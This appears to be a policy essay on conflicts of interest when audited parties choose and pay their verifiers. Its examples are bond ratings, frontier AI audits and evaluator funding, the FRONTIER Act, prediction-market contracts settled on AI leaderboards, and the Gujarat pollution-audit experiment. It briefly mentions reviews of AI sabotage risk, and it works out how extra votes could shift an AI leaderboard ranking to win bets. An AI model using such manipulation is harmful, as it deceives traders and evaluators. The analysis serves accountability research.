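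*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too and left the gap unchanged.

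The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a whole category. The rise cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer \$51,000 a year at 1974 prices, which implies an average issue of about \$51 million. This bias is small by the standards of AI benchmarks, but the savings gave issuers good reason to want it.

In the journal version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. These are the bonds for which the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, or the issuer had most to gain from a better rating.

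However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that, once issuers were paying them, agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The paper suggests that companies tell an agency more in private when they have a contract with it, so some of the higher ratings reflected good news that investors did not have.

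Both effects could have been at work. Weaker borrowers have the most to gain from leniency, but they may also have the most to explain in private, so the pattern across bonds does not cleanly separate the two explanations. The evidence is strong that ratings rose when issuers began to pay, but weaker on how much of the rise was a mistake. The second study is relevant to AI because an auditor with no ties to a company may also know less about it.

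In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) used about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P, along with the issuers' bond prices, to test whether the agencies protected their clients. An agency that did so would be slow to downgrade them, and their bond prices would fall well before it acted. Covitz and Harrison concluded that conflicts of interest had no important influence on rating changes and that the agencies acted mainly to protect their reputations.

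This contradicts the earlier result less directly than it seems to, because Jiang and colleagues studied the first ratings of new bonds, while Covitz and Harrison studied later changes. An agency might be generous to a new client and still downgrade it promptly when its finances worsen, since anyone watching the bond's price would notice a delay.

Conditions in the corporate bond market also favoured reputation as a check on rating agencies, because bonds trade at public prices, some issuers default, and each agency has many clients. The mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis were newer, so there was a shorter record against which to judge their ratings. Moody's employees later testified that the company had pushed them to put revenue and market share first. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage-backed securities whose findings agree with their own.

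AI audits have more in common with the ratings of mortgage securities. There are few large clients, the products are new, and no default or market price shows that an auditor was wrong.

### AI audits as they stand

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing in their sense, with deep access to confidential information, did not yet exist at the leading AI companies. They propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The best current work reaches the first level, and an early example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage work.

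Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. They typically test it once, and the company may update it later without asking them to test it again. Some companies' reports mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers cannot find out who paid for the test or whether the evaluator has other business with the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment should never depend on an audit's results. They recognise that this isn't enough, so they also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client for much of their revenue. Other fields often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit, which is difficult in an industry with so few leading developers. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other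 kinds of client.

Independent auditors are also hard to find. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members hold shares if they disclose them.

Some of the paper's contributors also have a stake, because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get more work if audits became common. Brundage leads a nonprofit institute, AVERI, which promotes auditing but does not plan to sell audits. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

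In the industry's own account, the developer controls the assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary". This limit has a sound security rationale, because assessors may handle models without their usual safeguards or learn how to defeat those safeguards. But it also makes auditors depend on the company's judgment of what information is necessary.

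The same report describes three different jobs for an assessor, who may check the company's own tests, test the model by other methods, or lend the company expertise it lacks. The last is closer to consulting than to auditing. A company that announces a "third-party assessment" could mean any of the three. The report even allows sufficiently independent company employees to do some of the open-ended testing.

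Outside checks can still be valuable. The Forum reports that repeating a company's tests often reveals subtle faults, such as errors in the original set-up or scores that change with small differences in wording. It considers such checks especially helpful when a company says its model falls just short of a danger threshold, where a small bias could matter most.

### Who funds the evaluators

Evaluators of advanced AI are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. They are also small, and the paper puts METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception, at 15 to 20. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this funding brittle, because small organisations can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they assess.

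METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free access and computing credits from them. An evaluator with this arrangement still has a stake in the result, since losing early access to one developer's models could hurt it more than losing a \$1 million contract would.

Access can also make an evaluator's work much more informative. When METR analysed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used the company's private expectations about its future models. Outside reviewers saw drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for its gpt-oss models and could criticise the methods before publication. Neither would have been possible with access only to the published models.

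Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on income from the companies they evaluate. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. Some companies have given government institutes deeper access than most other evaluators get, including to internal documents and models' step-by-step reasoning. But companies have mostly taken part voluntarily, so the institutes may still need their cooperation. Governments also have other interests, such as attracting AI companies or avoiding embarrassment over a model they use.

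### New York's compulsory bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools must buy a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law sets no passing mark.

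In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An employer may use no such tool, or may say that a human makes the real decision. Outsiders can't tell these employers apart from one that is hiding a bad result.

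Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software vendors and auditors decided for themselves. Auditors also found it very hard to get data from the companies.

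In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

None of these studies measured whether auditors skewed their figures to please clients. They show that an audit requirement can fail even without lenient auditors if the audited party controls whether an audit happens and what data the auditor sees.

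### Who would choose and pay the verifier

The newest American proposals try to reduce companies' control over their own audits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside check.

The first is a yearly compliance audit, which would check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It would apply to developers of the most advanced models if, over three years, they had revenue above \$50 million and spent at least \$1 billion on developing AI. The developer would hire the auditor and could pay it, but could not tie the fee to the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would then publish the report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety.

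The second check would apply only to developers with revenue above \$5 billion and AI spending of at least \$10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough and whether the company follows it.

IVOs would have stronger protection from their clients than the compliance auditors. An IVO would report at least every six months, or more often if it chose. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a critical one. The IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access, and officials could order a further assessment to check an earlier finding.

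But the developer would still choose its IVO. The bill bans fees that depend on results only for compliance audits. For IVOs, it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to later regulations. Neither the compliance audit rules nor the IVO provisions stop a developer from hiring a different firm next time, so the hidden \$4 million bonus could remain in both cases.

Other arrangements also leave the choice with the company:

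| Arrangement | Who chooses the outside body | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to results | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer, as critics read the bill | Not law |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, from accredited bodies | Typically the developer | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Company, from up to five approved bodies | Typically the company | Enacted in 2026 |
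| EU code of practice | Developer, if it can find a qualified evaluator | Developer gives evaluators free access | In use, voluntary |

The table's entries for the American schemes follow the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which concludes that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July 2026 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

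SB 813 would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body that the state attorney general had accredited. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a similar proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, under which developers could opt in to private certification in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Such protection makes certification more valuable to developers, and so gives them more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

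Connecticut's pilot, part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verification bodies. Their certificates would help companies in court but not protect them completely. A policy institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), so the pilot may eventually provide some evidence.

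The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Kahn notes that the code also requires developers of models with "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access. This saves evaluators a large expense, but they still need money for salaries.

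### Whether licensing and competition protect standards

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that governments struggle to write detailed safety rules for a technology that changes faster than they can legislate, and that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own work. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and helps to fund AVERI, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could then improve their methods without waiting for Congress.

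The licence is also meant to protect standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

In the earlier example, an auditor with three clients stood to lose half of its other business if exposed, so it had reason to be honest only if the chance of exposure was above 40%. If exposure meant losing its licence, and therefore all its business, that threshold would fall to about 14%. The rule might also lead some verifiers to report every conceivable problem to protect themselves. That would be safer than silence, but it would make serious warnings harder to pick out.

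Critics doubt that verifiers' mistakes would be discovered often enough. Suppose a lax verifier's client has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that reveals the verifier's failure. The verifier has a 90% chance of avoiding such a disaster for ten years ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), while earning fees every year. Government checks could expose the failure sooner, but only if officials have the expertise they were outsourcing. If only a handful of firms hold licences, officials may also hesitate to close one.

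The bill removes another possible penalty for carelessness. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is arguably justified, because a single disaster could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would accept that risk. But the immunity also covers ordinary negligence, so a verifier's main reason to be careful would be the fear of losing its licence or reputation.

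Competition doesn't necessarily favour the best verifiers either. In Jeon and Lovo's model, new rating agencies, possibly better than the established one, are free to enter the market. The established agency can still dominate even if it is rather incompetent, as long as people trust it to be sincere and agencies can't charge more for a low rating than for a high one. Banning fees that depend on results would meet the second condition. The ban is still sensible, because fees that rise with the rating would be worse, but it may leave a good newcomer with no easy way to prove itself.

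More fundamentally, verifiers would compete for developers' business, and developers want approval as well as accuracy. The Institute for Law and AI makes this its main objection and would require liability insurance instead. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events.

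Brundage and colleagues asked for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act would not settle how to pay them, but it would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how independent the verifiers are and what might threaten their independence. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, possibly before any developer was required to hire a verifier.

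## Scoring forecasts about AI and forecasts made by AI

Somebody has to decide whether a forecast came true, and people may have money on the answer. Forecasts still look easier to check than an auditor's judgment of an AI company, because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't, while an auditor can be wrong for years without anything exposing the mistake.

A settlement rule states what counts as the event, and which source to consult and when. The choice of definition can matter more than anything the forecaster knows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two questions sound similar. An executive who predicts "human-level AI by 2028" without defining it can later choose a definition that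 makes the prediction correct.

A rule also needs someone with the authority to apply it, because no wording covers every case. Whoever writes the rule may know that one source or definition favours a bet they hold, and whoever applies it may gain from a particular ruling.

### A contract on the best AI model

In 2025 Polymarket offered contracts on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the year. According to the rules reproduced by Struct, a website that displays trading records, the winner would be the company whose model had the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December. Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and the contracts used its scores with "style control" on, which adjusts for people's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. If the leaderboard was down at noon, the contracts would be resolved once it was back online.

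Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in first place at the end of the year, so each "Yes" contract on Google paid \$1 and each "Yes" on another company paid nothing. The result had become so certain that, in the last trades on one losing company, somebody bought 420 "No" contracts at 99.9 cents each, spending about \$419.58 to collect \$420.

Ties went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. This rule matters because Arena shows scores in whole points and the leaders are often close. Suppose Google and xAI are equally likely to lead, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of an exact tie is then about 8%. Because Google wins every tie, its contract is worth 54 cents and xAI's is worth 46 cents.

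Because of small differences in wording, two contracts can also rely on different rankings from the same page. A companion contract on the third-best model used the same leaderboard at the same minute, but Struct shows that it required style control to be off. The rules kept changing in 2026. The contract reproduced in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* used Arena's score and broke ties by the model's full name, including suffixes such as "-thinking". The contract in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* used Arena's rank and broke ties by score.

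That last change makes almost no difference to first place. Arena ranks a model by counting how many others beat it by more than the margins of error, so the highest-scoring model always has rank one, and ties for that rank are broken by score. The change matters more for lower places, where a new model with few votes has a wide margin of error and can rank above an older model with a slightly higher score.

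Several groups could know the result early or affect it:

| Who | What they may know early | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Release dates and private test ratings | Whether and when a model appears |
| Arena staff | Ratings and updates not yet published | When the page updates and which models qualify |
| Arena's visitors | Very little | Votes, if they can recognise a model's answers |
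| The contract's writer | Very little | The style setting, check time and tie rule |
| Whoever rules on disputes | Their own view of the dispute | The payout |

Visitors have more power than they seem to. Consider a new model that has won half of its 3,000 votes against similar opponents. Thirty extra votes in its favour would raise its share of wins from 50% to about 50.5%, and its rating by

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{1530}{1500} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}.$$

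That could be enough to change which model ranks first. A model with 30,000 votes would need about 300 extra votes for the same gain. Someone cheating would have to identify the model before its name appeared and get past whatever checks Arena runs for suspicious voting, but winnings from bets could make the effort worthwhile. By mid-2026, traders had exchanged \$1.91 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June.

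Arena's staff could affect the outcome of a contract that depends on the leaderboard without casting any votes. Suppose the contract settles at noon on the last day of the month, and a new model is ready to be added that morning. Whether staff publish the update at 11:30 or 12:30 could decide who gets paid. There is no public evidence that anyone at Arena has timed an update for this reason, and the staff may not even know which contracts depend on the leaderboard.

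Kalshi's equivalent for programming settles on the Coding Average at LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. According to 蕃新聞's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), later revisions to the table don't count, so a scoring error found after that time will stand. Kalshi listed nine companies, and if any other company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing.

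One of the unlisted companies is Abacus.AI, whose researchers helped create LiveBench. In August its model ranked fifth with a score of 82.47, about 3.5 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An eight-member forecasting panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. On that estimate, a full set of nine "Yes" contracts was worth 90.5 cents, so a reader who treated the prices as probabilities adding up to 100% would overestimate every listed company's chance. The people who run the source can have a competing product even when they have no bet on the result, though nothing suggests that LiveBench favours Abacus.AI's models.

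### Suspicious trades before releases

Many contracts about AI depend on when a company releases a model. The rules for a Gemini 3.0 contract, also on Struct, required public access to the model and a clear public announcement by Google. An open beta would count, but not a closed one. Google therefore controlled the release, and its announcement was part of the evidence for it.

In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than \$13,000 between them, according to The Information. In February 2026, Wired reported an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which found that 13 accounts with no trading history had bet a total of \$309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser (Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market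 Insider Trading* reproduces much of the article). Since March 2023, the firm had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI.

These figures justify an investigation but don't prove that insiders made the bets. The firm looked for new accounts, unusual histories and large stakes, and plenty of lucky gamblers fit that description. To judge the 13 accounts, one would also want to know how many new accounts had bet the other way and lost. All 13 might also belong to one person.

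OpenAI confirmed one case and fired the employee, who, according to its applications chief Fidji Simo, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the dismissal doesn't show who was behind any of the flagged accounts.

The one criminal case involving an AI company's employee is mainly about bets on Google searches rather than on AI. In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that Spagnuolo used confidential data to make about \$1.2 million on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. The profits came from bets on Google's list of the year's most-searched people, according to ABC News' *Google information security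 engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Polymarket's traders had given the person who topped the list almost no chance.

Gizmodo reported that the AlphaRaccoon account had also made more than \$150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Gemini 3.0. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention Gemini. It isn't safe to assume that this bet also used inside information, because outsiders were guessing at the launch date too and the odds were much less lopsided.

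Regulators filed a civil complaint on the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argued that the bets were gambling rather than regulated financial contracts, that American law did not cover a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) notes that the defence did not outright deny the use of internal information. If the court accepts the gambling argument, the ruling could weaken federal protection against insiders on every contract about AI.

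Google put Spagnuolo on leave and said that betting on confidential information seriously breached its policies. OpenAI also prohibits such bets, and other companies have been checking that their old rules on trading shares cover prediction markets. Kalshi bans traders who have inside information, who can influence the event, or who work for or are affiliated with the source that settles the contract. The last rule should exclude LiveBench's staff from contracts that LiveBench settles.

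Kalshi has enforced these rules outside AI. Its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) concerns George Santos, who traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address and made false or misleading statements that moved the price. He made \$17,839.57, and Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of four times his profit. Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets* reports that the exchange will also make users verify their employer before trading on some contracts. An August report by Tupikova (2026) is headlined *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*.

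An insider's bet can help people who only read the price, because it moves the price towards the truth, as professionals' bets do at a sharp bookmaker, although the insider's profit comes from less informed traders. This defence fails when the insider can affect the event. Suppose an engineer holds 50,000 contracts, bought at 40 cents, that pay \$1 each if a model comes out by Friday. The engineer makes \$30,000 if the model comes out on time and loses \$20,000 if it doesn't, so delaying the launch for another weekend of safety tests would cost the engineer \$50,000.

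### One performance, two rulings

The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics in the background, without a microphone, during the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. Traders had exchanged more than \$47.3 million on Kalshi's contracts about who would perform and over \$10 million on similar ones at Polymarket. The two venues reached different answers from the same broadcast, according to the law firm Steptoe.

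Polymarket's contract on whether Cardi B performed settled as "Yes", on the view that appearing live and in person was a performance. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its rules don't address. It stopped trading and paid out at the last price, 26 cents for each "Yes" and 74 cents for each "No".

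Someone with 100 "Yes" contracts therefore received \$26 at Kalshi and \$100 at Polymarket. On Kalshi, a trader who had paid 20 cents for each contract made \$6, while one who had paid 40 cents lost \$14, although neither had been more right about the show than the other.

Paying the last price avoids having to choose a winner, but it gives traders a reason to manipulate that price. If traders expect this remedy, predicting the ruling becomes more profitable than predicting the event, and a person with 100,000 contracts gains \$1,000 for every cent they can move the price in their favor before trading stops.

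Kalshi wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided what to pay. The commission it charged gave it no obvious reason to prefer "Yes" or "No", though an exchange may have a position through an affiliated trading firm. One trader complained to the CFTC and asked for about \$3,700. The CFTC stressed that the exchanges write their own rulebooks.

Polymarket's main international platform lets outsiders settle disputes. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a cash bond. If nobody challenges the proposed outcome within a set time, usually two hours, it stands. Repeated challenges lead to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and people with more tokens get more votes. Polymarket keeps some influence because it can still publish clarifications of its rules.

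Token holders can bet on the contracts they rule on, so people with a stake may still make the decision after it moves out of the company. The system penalises voters who end up in the minority, but the penalty may not be enough to deter dishonest votes. Suppose it is 0.1% of a voter's tokens, and a voter has \$1 million in tokens and \$10,000 that depends on the outcome. Voting dishonestly risks \$1,000, so it pays if it raises the chance of winning the bet by more than ten percentage points. The penalty also encourages honest voters to predict how others will vote, which may differ from their own judgment of what happened.

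Polymarket traders bet more than \$59 million on whether the company would launch its American platform before the end of 2025. The company had quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed over whether that made it "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the question went to a vote by token holders. The vote kept Polymarket from ruling directly on its own launch, but the company had still decided when to open the platform and to whom.

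Many questions about AI are at least as vague as the question of whether Cardi B performed. Two honest readers can disagree about what "released", "autonomous" or "human-level" means. A contract on a leaderboard avoids most of these disagreements by using a number, but it covers a narrower question than its title suggests.

### Companies that judge their own milestones

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, once gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI vaguely, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built one. Declaring AGI would have kept the new technology from Microsoft, so OpenAI had an incentive to declare it early.

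"Most economically valuable work" leaves much to judgement. Press reports in late 2024 described a further test in the contract, which was whether the technology could generate about \$100 billion in profit for early investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a company that forecasts its own profit has a stake in the forecast. Microsoft had the opposite interest and enough money to fight a declaration in court, which probably restrained OpenAI more than the definition did.

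In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032, even after AGI, but verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and could end its access to confidential research methods early. The panel therefore took over a decision worth billions of dollars to each side. The companies did not explain in their announcement who would choose the experts or how the panel would define AGI in practice.

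OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Fixed dates have replaced the judgement about AGI that the board, and then the panel, would have had to make. A claim of AGI is no easier to assess, but making one no longer frees OpenAI from those payments.

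Anthropic alone decides whether its threshold for AI-accelerated research has been met, with no counterparty like Microsoft. In November 2026 it ruled against itself by declaring the threshold met, three months after reporting that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

The declaration is difficult to score because it rested partly on what Anthropic expected of future models. If research later slows down, Anthropic can say its expectation was reasonable at the time. If research speeds up, nobody can tell whether the company should have expected it in August. METR's estimate, published five days before the declaration, makes it more credible, though METR's question was not identical to the one in the policy.

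The declaration also doesn't prove that Anthropic set aside its stake in the result, since it could have faced lawsuits for hiding a known risk from buyers of its shares. The declaration is good evidence that a company will sometimes declare its own threshold met, but weaker evidence that it will do so promptly when that is against its interests.

Forecasters have to distinguish between Anthropic declaring its threshold met and the event itself. A contract on whether Anthropic would make that declaration by the end of 2026 should resolve "Yes". But that contract is partly a forecast of what the company's lawyers and managers will choose to say, so readers can learn little about the technology from its price. A contract on whether AI had actually doubled the speed of Anthropic's research would need another authority to resolve it and much better data.

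### Leaderboards for AI forecasters

AI systems also make forecasts, and several projects rank them. Most of the questions are about elections, prices, conflicts and other public events, so the systems' makers can't decide the answers themselves.

| Project | Who runs it | Whose systems compete | How questions settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit | Models the institute runs itself, and outside teams' entries | Prediction markets and public data |
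| Metaculus's AI tournaments | Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Outside developers' bots, and Metaculus's own baseline bots | Metaculus applies each question's written rules |
| FutureX | Researchers at ByteDance, with university partners | Many companies' models, including ByteDance's | Public websites |

The first two projects have no leading AI model of their own to sell. Metaculus enters bots as a baseline for comparison, but it builds them from other companies' models. It has also accepted free model use from AI companies on behalf of contestants, a much smaller tie than Arena's \$100 million in sales. ByteDance has a direct stake in FutureX because it develops the Doubao models. In the first published results, in 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came first, so ByteDance at least did not arrange the test to put itself on top.

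Public outcomes make a false score risky, since anyone with the forecasts can recompute it. They leave the choice of questions open. Suppose two systems have these Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Political questions | Economic questions |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| System B | 0.13 | 0.15 |

With equal numbers of each kind of question, B wins with a score of 0.14 against A's 0.15. If 80% of the questions are political, A wins with 0.12 against B's 0.134. A takes the lead once political questions exceed 62.5% of the total. An organiser who knows roughly what each system is good at could choose the winner by setting the mix of questions before any of the events take place, even though every outcome and score would be correct.

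A system that forecasts on Friday can use news that wasn't available on Thursday, and a system that can search the web has an advantage over one that can't. The organiser must decide how to score skipped questions. If they are left out of the average, a system can improve its score by answering only the easy ones. Some leaderboards adjust for question difficulty, but someone has to choose how.

Even a fair contest needs a lot of questions. Suppose one system's Brier score is truly 0.01 better than another's, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. For the lead to be twice its standard error, the contest needs

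$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 = 900 \text{ questions}.$$

A forecasting contest needs more questions to distinguish skill from luck if many of them depend on the same election or the same week in the stock market. A company that enters several versions of its system in a contest of 100 questions can expect one version to do well by luck, and can advertise that one.

A company has even more of this discretion when it scores its own forecasting system on past events. It can choose the period and questions after seeing the results, and the model may have learned some of the answers in training. ForecastBench avoids the second problem by asking only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An AI company that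 ranks forecasting systems on how well they predict its own release dates would lack that independence in two ways, because it could enter its own system in the ranking and could also choose the dates.

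## Separating the scorer from the stake

An AI company that ranks forecasting systems by how well they predict its own release dates would keep much of its influence over the rankings if it handed the job to an outside scorer that it chose and paid. A company can affect a score by choosing the scorer, paying it, limiting what it sees or deciding what to publish, and most remedies remove only one or two of these means of influence. The best evidence on removing the first two comes from a field experiment with factories in India.

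### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. Auditors needed a licence, which they could lose for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

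These safeguards didn't work. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 (about \$200), so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

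1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A common pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
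4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories that still chose their own auditors. The researchers compared how often the audits and the surprise checks gave readings for smoke particles just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

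| Who chose the auditor | Audit readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 73% | 19% |
| Chance | 39% | 14% |

At the factories that chose their own auditors, 7% of audits found particle levels above the limit, compared with 59% of the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, those auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to about 6% of readings.

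Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at factories assigned to them by lot than at their other factories. So even if more honest firms volunteered for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones discharged cleaner waste water. This finding is less secure than the one about false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

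The reform left two weaknesses in place. Around 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year under either system. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment just for that day. Similarly, an AI company could give a randomly chosen evaluator a special version of its model.

### Which changes mattered

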